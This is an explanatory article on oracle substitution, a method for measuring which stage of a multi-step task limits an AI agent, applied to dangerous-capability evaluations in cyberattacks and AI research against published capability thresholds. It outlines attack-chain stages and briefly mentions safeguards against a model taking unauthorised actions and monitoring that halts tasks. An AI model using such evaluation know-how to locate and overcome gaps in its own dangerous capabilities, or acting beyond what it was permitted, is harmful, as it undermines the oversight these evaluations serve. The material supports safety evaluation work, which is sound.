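# Using oracle substitution to find which subskill limits an AI agent's dangerous capability

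## Agents, stages and capability thresholds

Oracle substitution is a way to find which part of a long task an AI system cannot yet do. Evaluators give the system the correct answer for one part, leave the rest to it, and measure how much more often it finishes the whole task. The method matters for AI safety because the companies that build the most advanced models have promised stronger safeguards once a model can do certain kinds of serious harm. A model may fail at tasks that test for these abilities for some time before it succeeds, and during that time evaluators want to know what it still lacks.

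### Agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it instructions and a description of the tools. When the model outputs an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to a record that the model takes as input before its next action. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget of time or money runs out. The record of a long job can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so many scaffolds also keep notes for the model. Some divide the work among several copies of it.

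RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has compared an agent with people using chatbots on the same practice hacking challenges (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). In an earlier RAND study, novices and technically trained people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with simple prompts and a person on hand to deal with stuck processes. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models inside Claude Code were also newer than the chatbots, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold, but it is still a good reason to test the model and its scaffold together.

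### Stages and subskills

Suppose a museum keeps a folder of two hundred reports, budgets and minutes, and someone asks an agent how much visitor numbers rose between 2019 and 2023. The agent first searches the folder for documents that give visitor numbers. It then picks out the two figures, subtracts one from the other, and writes a reply that names its sources. Each of these steps is a stage, which is a part of the task with its own input and output. The search produces a short list of documents, which is the input for the next stage.

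Now suppose the search turns up an old budget in which the museum forecast 470,000 visitors for 2023, when the true number was 455,000. The 2019 figure of 412,000 is right. The agent copies both numbers and subtracts correctly, then reports a rise of 58,000 in a clear sentence with a reference. The right answer is 43,000. The three stages after the search went well, but the reply is wrong because they relied on the wrong document. Sometimes an agent catches an error like this. It may notice the word "forecast" in a heading and search again, so real runs don't always follow the stages in order.

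A subskill is an ability that a stage requires. Subskills and stages do not match one to one. The museum agent, for example, needs careful reading both to judge which documents are relevant and to pick out the figures, so weak reading can hurt its performance at both stages.

Security specialists divide cyberattacks into stages too, partly so that defenders can see where to interrupt one. A widely used list is the Cyberattack Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, adapted it at Google DeepMind for testing AI models. In outline its seven stages are:

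1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the means of attack.
3. Delivery: getting those means to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a weakness to get in.
5. Installation: securing a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised system from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attack was for, such as copying or destroying data.

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded cases in which people tried to use AI in attacks, and concluded that existing tests of AI models covered the attack chain unevenly. Evaluators had paid much attention to exploitation but little to reconnaissance, staying hidden or keeping access, where the researchers thought models showed significant potential.

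Research in machine learning has no list of the same standing, but most projects involve similar work. A researcher reads what others have done, chooses an idea and designs an experiment that could show the idea to be wrong. The researcher then writes the code, runs it on expensive hardware, interprets the results and writes them up. The order is loose, since a puzzling result may send the researcher back to the code or the idea. Errors can also stay hidden for longer than in the museum, where anyone can check a visitor number against the right report in a minute. A poor choice of idea may become apparent only after weeks of computation, and a bug in the code can produce a result that looks just like a discovery.

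### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a document that sets these thresholds for their own models. The documents differ in what they cover, and all three were revised in 2026 or had revisions begun that year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. OpenAI worries that self-improvement could make AI systems harder for people to control. The company rates dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical, and promises not to deploy a model with such capabilities until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

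According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The first condition requires a very high standard in two neighbouring abilities, finding a weakness and exploiting it, while the second covers the whole attack. A model could in principle meet one condition and not the other.

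On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The evidence came from automated benchmarks and from expert assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. It also added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and accepted that this would sometimes halt legitimate work.

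In November OpenAI rated two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI also rated Astra, but not Sol, High for self-improvement. The definitions behind these ratings are not settled. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework.

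Google derives its thresholds somewhat like a division into stages. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. Cyber has one such level, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

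Google has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first, acceleration, once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the second, automation, once it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into working routines than from a model alone, so testing a model by itself would be a poor guide to whether it has reached the first level.

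Google also sets alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model reaches the critical level, Google will release it outside the company only after its governance body has approved a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the two research levels, the same rule applies to high-risk use inside Google. The company also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, with the strictest protection for the automation level.

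The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research and development. For the last, Anthropic currently assesses only AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible and substantial cause. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much such help.

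Crossing an Anthropic threshold does not automatically halt development. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company cannot make the field safe alone. Its plans for the research threshold include logs of all critical development work and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It still commits to delaying development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

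Most of the cyber and research thresholds describe large pieces of finished work, such as a complete attack or the output of a whole research team, which no company can easily test for. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

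### What a single score leaves open

The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs in which an agent completes the whole task. It is the right measure if the worry is about completed attacks or completed research. But evaluators can't tell from that number alone why an agent failed or how close it came.

Rodriguez and colleagues reported, for example, that an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, solved 11 of 50 security challenges. It solved both of the simplest ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. These results show that the model's success rate fell as difficulty rose, but not why it failed the other 39 challenges. The researchers also complained that a high score on one kind of challenge may worry defenders but gives them little idea where to spend their money.

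Suppose two agents each score zero on twenty questions like the museum one. The first never finds the right documents. The second always finds them and picks out the right figures, but then gets the subtraction wrong. A programmer could probably fix the second agent in an afternoon by adding a calculator to its scaffold. The first agent is hard to assess because its later stages never had the right documents to work with, so its arithmetic might be anywhere from faultless to hopeless.

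The second question, how close the agent came, is also hard to answer because the success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose a task has ten stages, each stage succeeds 60% of the time when all the earlier ones have succeeded, and the agent never repairs an error. The end-to-end success rate is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, and an evaluator who ran the task fifty times would most likely see no successes. If each stage improves to 80%, the end-to-end rate rises to about 11%, and at 90% it is about 35%. Success rates differ between real stages, and agents sometimes recover from errors, but an agent can still get much better at every part of a task while its score stays near zero, and the score can then climb quickly.

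This matters for thresholds like Google's alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. A model that scores zero could be years away from that level, or it could need only one repair, which might come from a better scaffold rather than a new model. Evaluators can often find the first mistake in the record of a failed run, but the record doesn't show how the rest of the run would have gone without that mistake. Evaluators can learn this about the first museum agent by giving it the right documents and letting it continue.

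## How a stage is replaced with the correct answer, and what "bottleneck" can mean

Giving the museum agent the right documents and letting it finish is an oracle substitution. An oracle is any source of correct output for a stage, such as an expert's annotation or the answer key that comes with a benchmark. The experiment has five steps:

1. Fix the stage boundaries. The evaluators decide where each stage ends and what its output looks like. The museum agent's search ends with a short list of documents.
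2. Measure the baseline. The agent does the whole task unaided, with no stage's answer supplied, often enough to give a stable success rate.
3. Supply the oracle's output at one stage. The evaluators swap the agent's list of documents for a correct one.
4. Run everything after that stage again. The agent works from the new list, with the same model, scaffold and budget as before.
5. Compare the two end-to-end success rates.

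The difference between the two rates is the substitution gain. If S(0) is the unaided end-to-end success rate and S(i) is the rate with stage i replaced, the gain is

G(i) = S(i) − S(0).

An agent that answers 30% of the museum questions unaided and 75% when given the right documents has a substitution gain of 45 percentage points for its search stage.

In single-stage substitution, evaluators replace one stage with the correct answer, restore the agent's own work, and then replace another stage. In cumulative substitution, they leave each correct answer in place and add the next, so the agent first gets the documents, then the documents and the figures, and so on. The gain for each stage is the increase in score over the previous step. If the evaluators continue through the last stage, these gains add up to the difference between the unaided score and a perfect score, which single-stage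 gains don't necessarily do.

When an evaluator replaces only a later stage, the correct answer for that stage could be either of two numbers. In the museum run that went wrong, the agent's search had failed, and it was using the forecast of 470,000 visitors when it subtracted. The evaluator could supply 43,000, the true answer to the question, and the agent would reply correctly. But this overrides every earlier mistake, so it exaggerates what better subtraction would achieve. The evaluator could instead supply 58,000, the correct difference between the two figures the agent actually had. The reply would still be wrong, but it would match that of an agent that had improved only at subtraction. In cumulative substitution the two numbers are the same, because the earlier stages are already right.

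Boundaries are also hard to draw when an agent moves back and forth between stages. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that repair software faults, avoided this problem by putting correct information into the agent's opening instructions. It supplied five kinds of information, alone and in combination, and used all five together to estimate the best attainable score. One kind was the command that runs a project's existing tests, together with a list of the tests that must still pass after the repair. The instructions told the agent to trust this information, which reduced random variation between runs, and the agent had to find out everything else by exploring. Because the agent can use a supplied answer at any point, this design measures the value of a piece of information more directly than the value of a stage.

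*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) is closer to the cumulative form. It divides answering practical questions about business software into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and composing the answer. It tests models with no help, then with the facts, then with the conclusion. A large rise in performance between the first two settings means that recall limits the model, and a large rise between the second and third means that reasoning does.

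### Ceiling analysis and human stand-ins

The method is older than language-model agents. By 2010 the computer scientist Andrew Ng was teaching it to Stanford students as "error analysis" in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. In his later online course he called it ceiling analysis, and his main example was a program that reads text in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. The program finds the regions that contain text, divides each region into characters, and identifies each character. Engineers score it by the share of characters it gets right.

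Unaided, the program scores 72%. The engineers then mark by hand where the text is in every test photograph and feed those regions to the second stage, and the score rises to 89%. Next they also mark where each character begins and ends, which brings it to 90%. Supplying the identity of each character as well takes it to 100%, as it must. The slides Ng, in *Application example*, used for the course give the same four figures:

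| Stages made perfect | Accuracy | Rise over previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | |
| Finding text | 89% | 17 points |
| Finding text, separating characters | 90% | 1 point |
| All three | 100% | 10 points |

The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to real systems. Ng treats each rise as a ceiling on what work at that stage could achieve. Improving the text finder could add up to 17 points, while even a large team working on character separation could add at most one.

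However, the one-point gain for character separation assumes that the text finder is already perfect. The example doesn't measure what perfect separation would add to the current program. The ceiling can also be wrong in practice, because engineers sometimes tune later stages to cope with the errors of earlier ones. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which correcting one stage of an image-captioning system made the final caption worse.

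Ng wanted to save engineers' time. His second example is a face-recognition program in which perfect background removal raises accuracy from 85% to 85.1%, and perfect face detection then raises it to 91%. In the lecture, transcribed as *18_application-example-photo-ocr note18* (2018), he described a real team in which two engineers spent about eighteen months on background removal and published a paper on it, then found that it made little difference to the product.

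The order in which engineers replace the stages can affect the result. In Stanford's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, a student asked Ng whether a different order would give the same numbers, and he answered that there was no guarantee. He said that sometimes there is a natural order, and otherwise people pick one. They also often change one component, put it back and move on to the next, as in single-stage substitution. Another option is to average a stage's gain over all possible orders, which gives the stage's Shapley value.

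Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, ran a full experiment of this kind with people as the oracle. The software they studied finds people in photographs. It extracts visual features such as edges, uses them to detect body parts, checks whether the parts are arranged like a body, and removes duplicate detections. Paid online workers took over different portions of this process. To replace the part detector, for example, ten workers labelled each small patch of a photograph as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, other body part or background. The software's own later stages then used these labels.

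The researchers used 50 photographs from an easier collection and 100 from a harder one. The software alone scored 0.71 on the easier set and 0.46 on the harder, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means finding more people with fewer false alarms. On the harder set, having people detect the body parts raised the score by up to 0.24. Having people remove duplicates while viewing the whole image raised it by up to 0.15. Having people judge the arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference, so the researchers named part detection the weakest link.

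The workers saw the patches one at a time, in random order. Parikh and Zitnick explained in a companion paper, *Human-Debugging of Machines*, that a human stand-in must have the same information as the component it replaces. A worker who saw the whole photograph would recognise the person at once and so do the later stages' job as well.

Ng's hand-marked labels are perfect, so they give an upper limit on the possible improvement. Parikh and Zitnick described their gains as lower bounds because their workers were sometimes distracted and made mistakes. They also pointed out that the arrangement stage might matter more in a system with weaker part detection, which their analysis did not take into account. People who did the whole task themselves from entire colour or grey photographs did better than every mixture of human and machine stages. People probably don't divide the task the way the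 software did, so even perfect versions of its stages might not be the best way to find a person.

### Neighbouring methods

Evaluators have other ways to look for a weak stage, and it is easy to mistake their results for substitution gains.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how far the score falls. Ng's example is a spam filter that scores 99.9% with all its refinements and 94% without them. When the engineers remove the refinements one after another, the largest drop, from 98.9% to 95%, comes from losing the part that analyses the text of the email. Ablation shows how much a component contributes now, while oracle substitution shows how much more it could contribute. If the museum agent's calculator never makes a mistake, removing it may ruin the answers, but its substitution gain is zero because its outputs are already correct.

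Evaluators can also score a stage on its own by giving the agent a prepared input and checking only that stage's output. This measures how good the agent is at that stage, but not how much improving it would help the whole task. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a self-driving car with one component that detects cars, one that detects pedestrians and one that plans a path. Each component performs as well as a person given the same input, but the car drives worse than a person who can see the road. The planner lacks information that neither detector supplies, such as the position of the lane markings. The engineers could improve all three components without finding the fault, because it lies in how they divided the task.

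A third approach is to use a stronger model for one stage. This measures a gain that engineers could get today, whereas an oracle's perfect output may be out of reach for years. But the stronger model is not perfect, so a small gain could mean either that the stage matters little or that both models are bad at it. If the evaluators use the stronger model for every stage, they learn how much the agent improves but not which stage was responsible.

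The easiest method is to read the records of failed runs and label the stage where each went wrong. Ng illustrates it with a program that finds a cat in a photograph and crops the picture around it, then decides whether the cat is Siamese. If 90 of 100 errors come from bad crops, the engineers should work on the cropping. Some errors are hard to label, because a crop may be poor but still good enough for an expert to recognise the breed, and two careful readers might then blame different stages. Ng resolves these cases with a small oracle substitution, replacing the crop with a correct one and running the second stage again.

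The same difficulty appears in agents' records, which are much longer. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method for finding the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Applying that definition requires imagining the step replaced with a correct one. The survey points out that agreement among readers about where the error is does not establish that a repair there would work.

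### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

People call a stage a bottleneck for at least four reasons. It may have the lowest success rate, bring the largest gain when evaluators replace its output with the correct answer, or still fail when all the other stages are perfect. In writing about cyberattacks, it may be the stage that requires the most resources from a human attacker.

Take a task with three stages, A, B and C. Stage A succeeds 50% of the time. Stage B succeeds 80% of the time when A has succeeded, and C succeeds 90% of the time when both A and B have. The agent never repairs an error, so it completes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 of its runs. Evaluators now make one stage perfect at a time, in the sense that it always produces the right output for the input it gets:

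| Stage | Success rate | End-to-end rate with this stage perfect | Substitution gain | End-to-end rate with only the other two perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| C | 90% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Stage A is the bottleneck in all of the first three senses, as the weakest stage always is in a chain of this kind. Making a stage perfect divides the end-to-end rate by that stage's success rate, so perfecting the weakest stage brings the largest gain. When all the other stages are perfect, the end-to-end rate equals the success rate of the remaining stage.

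The size of each gain still depends on the order in which stages are replaced. Cumulative substitution from the front gives end-to-end rates of 0.72, 0.90 and 1, so the gains are 0.36 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.10 for C. Working from the back gives rates of 0.40, 0.50 and 1, so the gains are 0.04 for C, 0.10 for B and 0.50 for A. Small gains are also hard to measure. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error on C's gain of 0.04 is about 0.07, so chance could easily hide it. Evaluators would need roughly 1,200 runs in each condition for the gain to be twice its standard error.

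The figure of 0.72 also assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently of each other. The unaided rate of 0.36 does not, because it follows directly from how the three success rates are defined. The evaluators measured B's 80% in runs where A had succeeded. When they make A perfect, B also has to deal with runs in which A would have failed, and those may be harder. If B succeeds in only 40% of them, and C still succeeds 90% of the time, the end-to-end rate rises to 0.54 and A's gain is 0.18, half of what the table gives. This is a good reason to run the substitution and not just multiply the success rates.

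*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the same multiplication to model production in firms. Its name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger although thousands of other components worked. In the model, a worker's skill is the share of a product's value expected to survive that worker's task. Workers' mistakes are independent, and expected output is proportional to the product of all the skills. Skill at one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks go well, which Kremer used to explain why firms group workers of similar skill together. The same is true of the three-stage chain, where making C perfect adds 0.04 to the unaided agent's success rate but 0.08 once A is perfect.

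Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. This assumption fits agents less well. If an agent can tell when stage A has failed, and its attempts are independent, five tries raise a 50% success rate at that stage to about 97%. Allowing more tries could then remove the bottleneck without improving the underlying subskill. But if the agent fails because it has misunderstood the task, it will probably make the same mistake each time.

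The first three senses of "bottleneck" can pick out different stages when the quality of one stage's output affects how hard the next stage is. Suppose a version of the museum agent has a search that always finds the right documents but returns them in a list of forty. The agent picks out the right figures from that list 40% of the time, but would do so 95% of the time from a short list. It subtracts correctly 70% of the time and always writes a good reply, so it answers 28% of questions correctly unaided.

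Perfect picking would raise this to 70%, a short list from a perfect search to about 67%, and perfect subtraction only to 40%. Picking out figures is the bottleneck in two senses, since it has the lowest success rate in real runs and the largest substitution gain. But when every other stage is perfect, picking succeeds 95% of the time and subtraction only 70%. An evaluator who scored each stage in isolation, on tidy inputs, would also identify subtraction as the bottleneck. If there is time to fix only one thing, fixing picking would help most, though shortening the list would help nearly as much. Subtraction matters more to someone who wants to know what will limit the agent after the other stages have improved.

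### Stages that are expensive for people

Rodriguez and colleagues used the fourth sense in their framework for Google DeepMind. They chose seven representative types of attack from their records of AI misuse and other real incidents. These include phishing, malware, denial of service and the use of previously unknown flaws. They then asked which stages are hardest for an attacker, because AI could do the most damage by making those stages easier.

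The answer came partly from records of past breaches and partly from ten Google experts in offensive security. For each stage of thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, the experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat the attackers' work without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost, so one attack could have several.

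Weaponization, the preparation of the means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the estimated resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. The final stage, actions on objectives, averaged 18%, but only 11% without the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which was unusually resource-intensive. Exploitation took just under 10%, and installation took the least, about 3%. These numbers are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, although a second expert commented wherever there had been only one.

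Cost helps a defender see where AI might make attacks cheaper, or where a new obstacle would hurt attackers most, but it is a poor guide to where an agent will fail. The experts estimated what it takes to complete each stage successfully, so their figures describe how long a person needs to succeed, not how often an agent would. Paying a specialist to read public documents for weeks is expensive, but a model can read them quickly and cheaply. A judgement that takes the specialist ten minutes adds little to the cost, yet it may be what stops the agent. Some of the cost is for equipment, which no subskill can replace.

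The success rates of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the old model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, do not follow the amount of human resources each stage takes. The model solved 30% of the challenges in malware development, which is close to the resource-intensive weaponization stage, and 11% of those in gathering information. It did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with 6%, although exploitation took less than a tenth of the human resources, and best at avoiding detection and attribution, with 40%. The comparison is loose because the groups of challenges do not match the stages exactly. Writing an exploit, for example, could belong to either weaponization or exploitation. The groups may also have differed in difficulty, and with only 50 challenges, a few lucky successes could change the order. The scores are for separate challenges, so they identify a bottleneck only in the sense of the lowest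 success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure how much more often the model would complete a whole attack if someone supplied the result of its weakest stage.

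## When two weak subskills interact

Single-stage substitution measures how much one correct answer helps while every other stage stays weak. An agent with two weak stages may gain little from either correct answer alone but a great deal from both together.

In a hypothetical chain of three stages, A, B and C succeed 20%, 20% and 90% of the time. The stages are independent, all three must succeed, and the agent never repairs an error, so its unaided success rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036. Making either A or B alone perfect raises this to 0.18, a gain of 0.144. Making both perfect raises it to 0.9, a gain of 0.864, which is three times the sum of the separate gains.

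The interaction effect is the difference between the joint gain and that sum. In terms of end-to-end success rates it is

I(A, B) = S(A, B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(0),

where S(A, B) is the rate with both stages replaced, S(A) and S(B) are the rates with one replaced, and S(0) is the unaided rate. In the example it is 0.9 − 0.18 − 0.18 + 0.036 = 0.576, so two thirds of the joint gain appears only when both stages are fixed.

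Two stages can show a positive interaction even when neither influences the other. Here the stages are independent, and the interaction arises because a run succeeds only if both stages do. It would disappear if evaluators measured the effect of repairs as a ratio of success rates, since each repair alone multiplies the success rate by five and both together multiply it by twenty-five.

In a chain like this the interaction equals c(1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the success rates of stages A and B and c is that of the rest of the chain, so it is large only when both stages are weak. Suppose A and B succeed 80% of the time instead of 20%. Perfecting either one alone still adds 0.144, but perfecting both now adds only 0.324. An evaluator who looked only at the separate gains could not distinguish the two agents, but their unaided scores of 3.6% and 57.6% would strongly suggest which one is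 weak at both stages.

If an agent always fails at both stage A and stage B, replacing only one of them with an oracle doesn't improve its score, so testing the stages one at a time makes it look as if neither matters. Failure at one stage hides the agent's ability or weakness at another, which is called masking. The risk of masking is greatest for agents that score near zero.

### When either fix does the same job

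Interactions can also be negative, as with the museum agent whose search returned forty documents. Perfect picking alone raises its score from 28% to 70%, and a shorter list alone raises it to 66.5%. With both, the score is still 70%, because shortening the list can't improve picking that is already perfect.

| Agent | Unaided | Gain from one fix | Gain from the other | Gain from both | Interaction |
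| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of 20%, 20%, 90% | 3.6% | 14.4 points | 14.4 points | 86.4 points | +57.6 points |
| Chain of 80%, 80%, 90% | 57.6% | 14.4 points | 14.4 points | 32.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Museum agent with a long list | 28% | 42 points | 38.5 points | 42 points | −38.5 points |

For the museum agent, adding up the separate gains gives a total of 80.5 points, which would take its score past 100%. The practical advice is also the opposite of the advice for the weak chain. Engineers should make only the easier of the two repairs.

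### When a fix makes the result worse

A substitution gain can be negative. This can happen when two components make opposite errors and a later component has learned to use the combination. If engineers then correct only one of the errors, the later component loses a pattern it relied on.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe this case in *Fixes That Fail* and measure a related one in software for self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and other models use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers compared two versions of the distance model, the second of which made smaller errors on the standard measure (1.21 against 1.28). They retrained the detectors on each version's output so that the detectors could adapt to it.

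With one widely used detector, the better distance model lowered the score for cars from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, and for pedestrians from 34.42 to 27.64. A second detector also did slightly worse on cars, but its pedestrian score barely changed. The researchers think the car scores fell because the new model was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, where most cars are. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate, but the first detector had also trained on people farther away, whose outlines were noisier with the new model. When Wu and colleagues trained that detector on nearby pedestrians alone, the new model raised its pedestrian score from 30.53 to 34.20.

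Giving the first detector the true distances raised its score for cars to 68.06, about 28 points above the original. A stage can therefore have a large substitution gain even when a modest improvement at that stage makes the whole system worse.

### Three components of a captioning system

Nushi and colleagues looked for these effects in a system that captions photographs. Its detector lists words that seem to fit the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model without access to the picture turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

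The researchers took 1,000 photographs and paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output. For the detector, workers added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and the researchers deleted these. Like the model, the workers could not see the picture when they marked the captions. For the reranker, they chose the best captions from its top ten. Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its ratings were 4 or 5.

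| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

The reranker was the most useful component to improve, though the system's designers had expected it to be the detector. The complete set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, of which $900 was spent on the language model, the component that brought the smallest gain.

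The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so the components seem almost independent on average. However, the 1.6-point difference combines the interactions of three pairs and of all three components together, so positive and negative effects may have cancelled. Only 80.8% of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the reranker's top ten, so perfect reranking alone could not have exceeded that figure. The full set of corrections did, so better words and sentences put good captions into some lists that had lacked one, which is evidence of a positive interaction. For other photographs, a corrected word list and a better choice from the old captions may each have been enough alone, which would make the interaction negative.

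The averages also don't show that some captions got worse. In one photograph a teddy bear wore glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, in which a better output from one component makes the system's result worse.

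This happened especially often with activities. Even when given a correct list of activities, the language model could still produce a phrase such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, so the captions were slightly better when the detector's activity mistakes were left in. That difference is only eleven photographs and could be chance, but it fits the individual failures. The researchers concluded that a better detector would need a better language model to go with it.

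### Who gets the credit

In cumulative substitution, the evaluator credits the whole interaction effect to whichever stage is replaced later. In the weak chain, replacing A and then B gives a gain of 0.144 for A and 0.72 for B. B's figure is its separate gain of 0.144 plus the interaction of 0.576. Replacing B first swaps the two gains, so the order alone determines which of two equally weak stages receives five times as much credit as the other.

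If the interaction is negative, the later stage loses credit instead. For the museum agent, perfect picking adds 42 points if substituted first and 3.5 if substituted after the short list. The same caution applies to PentestEval, which benchmarks security-testing agents and has a cumulative design. A cumulative result does correctly show how much each repair will add if engineers make the repairs in the same order.

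The most complete remedy is to test every combination of replaced and unreplaced stages. With n stages there are 2^n combinations, which is eight for three stages and 128 for the seven stages of the attack chain. At 100 runs each, the attack chain would need 12,800 runs. Testing only the unaided agent, then replacing each stage alone and each pair of stages, would take 29 conditions, or 2,900 runs. That would reveal most simple interactions, but if three stages never succeed, replacing any two stages will bring no gain.

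Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single gain, because an evaluator has to estimate four success rates instead of two. If the rates are similar and the runs are independent, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so the evaluator needs twice as many runs in each condition to get the same precision.

Processor designers have worked with the same problem for decades. *Using Interaction Costs for Microarchitectural Bottleneck Analysis* (Fields, Bodík and colleagues, 2003) defines the "interaction cost" of two delays as the time a program would save if both disappeared, minus the sum of the times it would save if each disappeared alone. This is the formula above with time saved in place of success gained.

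Their examples use cache misses, which are delays while a processor waits for data from slower memory. If two equally long misses happen at the same time, removing one saves nothing, because the program still waits for the other. Removing both saves the full wait, so the interaction cost is positive. If two misses of 100 cycles each instead happen one after the other, while 100 cycles of arithmetic run alongside them, removing either miss shortens the total from 200 cycles to 100. Removing both saves no more, because the arithmetic still takes 100 cycles, so the interaction cost is −100.

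Fields and colleagues call positive interactions "parallel" and negative ones "serial". These names are confusing when applied to agents, because an agent's stages usually run one after another, yet their interaction is positive, and therefore "parallel", if all of them must succeed. The researchers' advice to designers is easier to apply to agents. When the interaction is zero, designers can work on the two problems separately. When it is positive, some of the benefit comes only from fixing both. When it is negative, they can fix whichever is easier.

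The researchers also wanted to avoid simulating every combination, so they recorded which operations in a program had to wait for which others, then calculated how the total time would change without a given delay. Evaluators of agents have no comparable shortcut, because an agent may act differently after receiving a correct answer, and they have to run it to find out what happens.

### Shapley values and CapaBench

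The Shapley value averages a stage's gain over all orders of repair, so with only two repairs it splits the interaction equally. In the weak chain, A and B would each receive 0.144 + 0.288 = 0.432, half of the joint gain. This division is fair, but it doesn't predict the result of either repair. Perfecting A yields an improvement of 0.144 if done alone and 0.72 if done after B.

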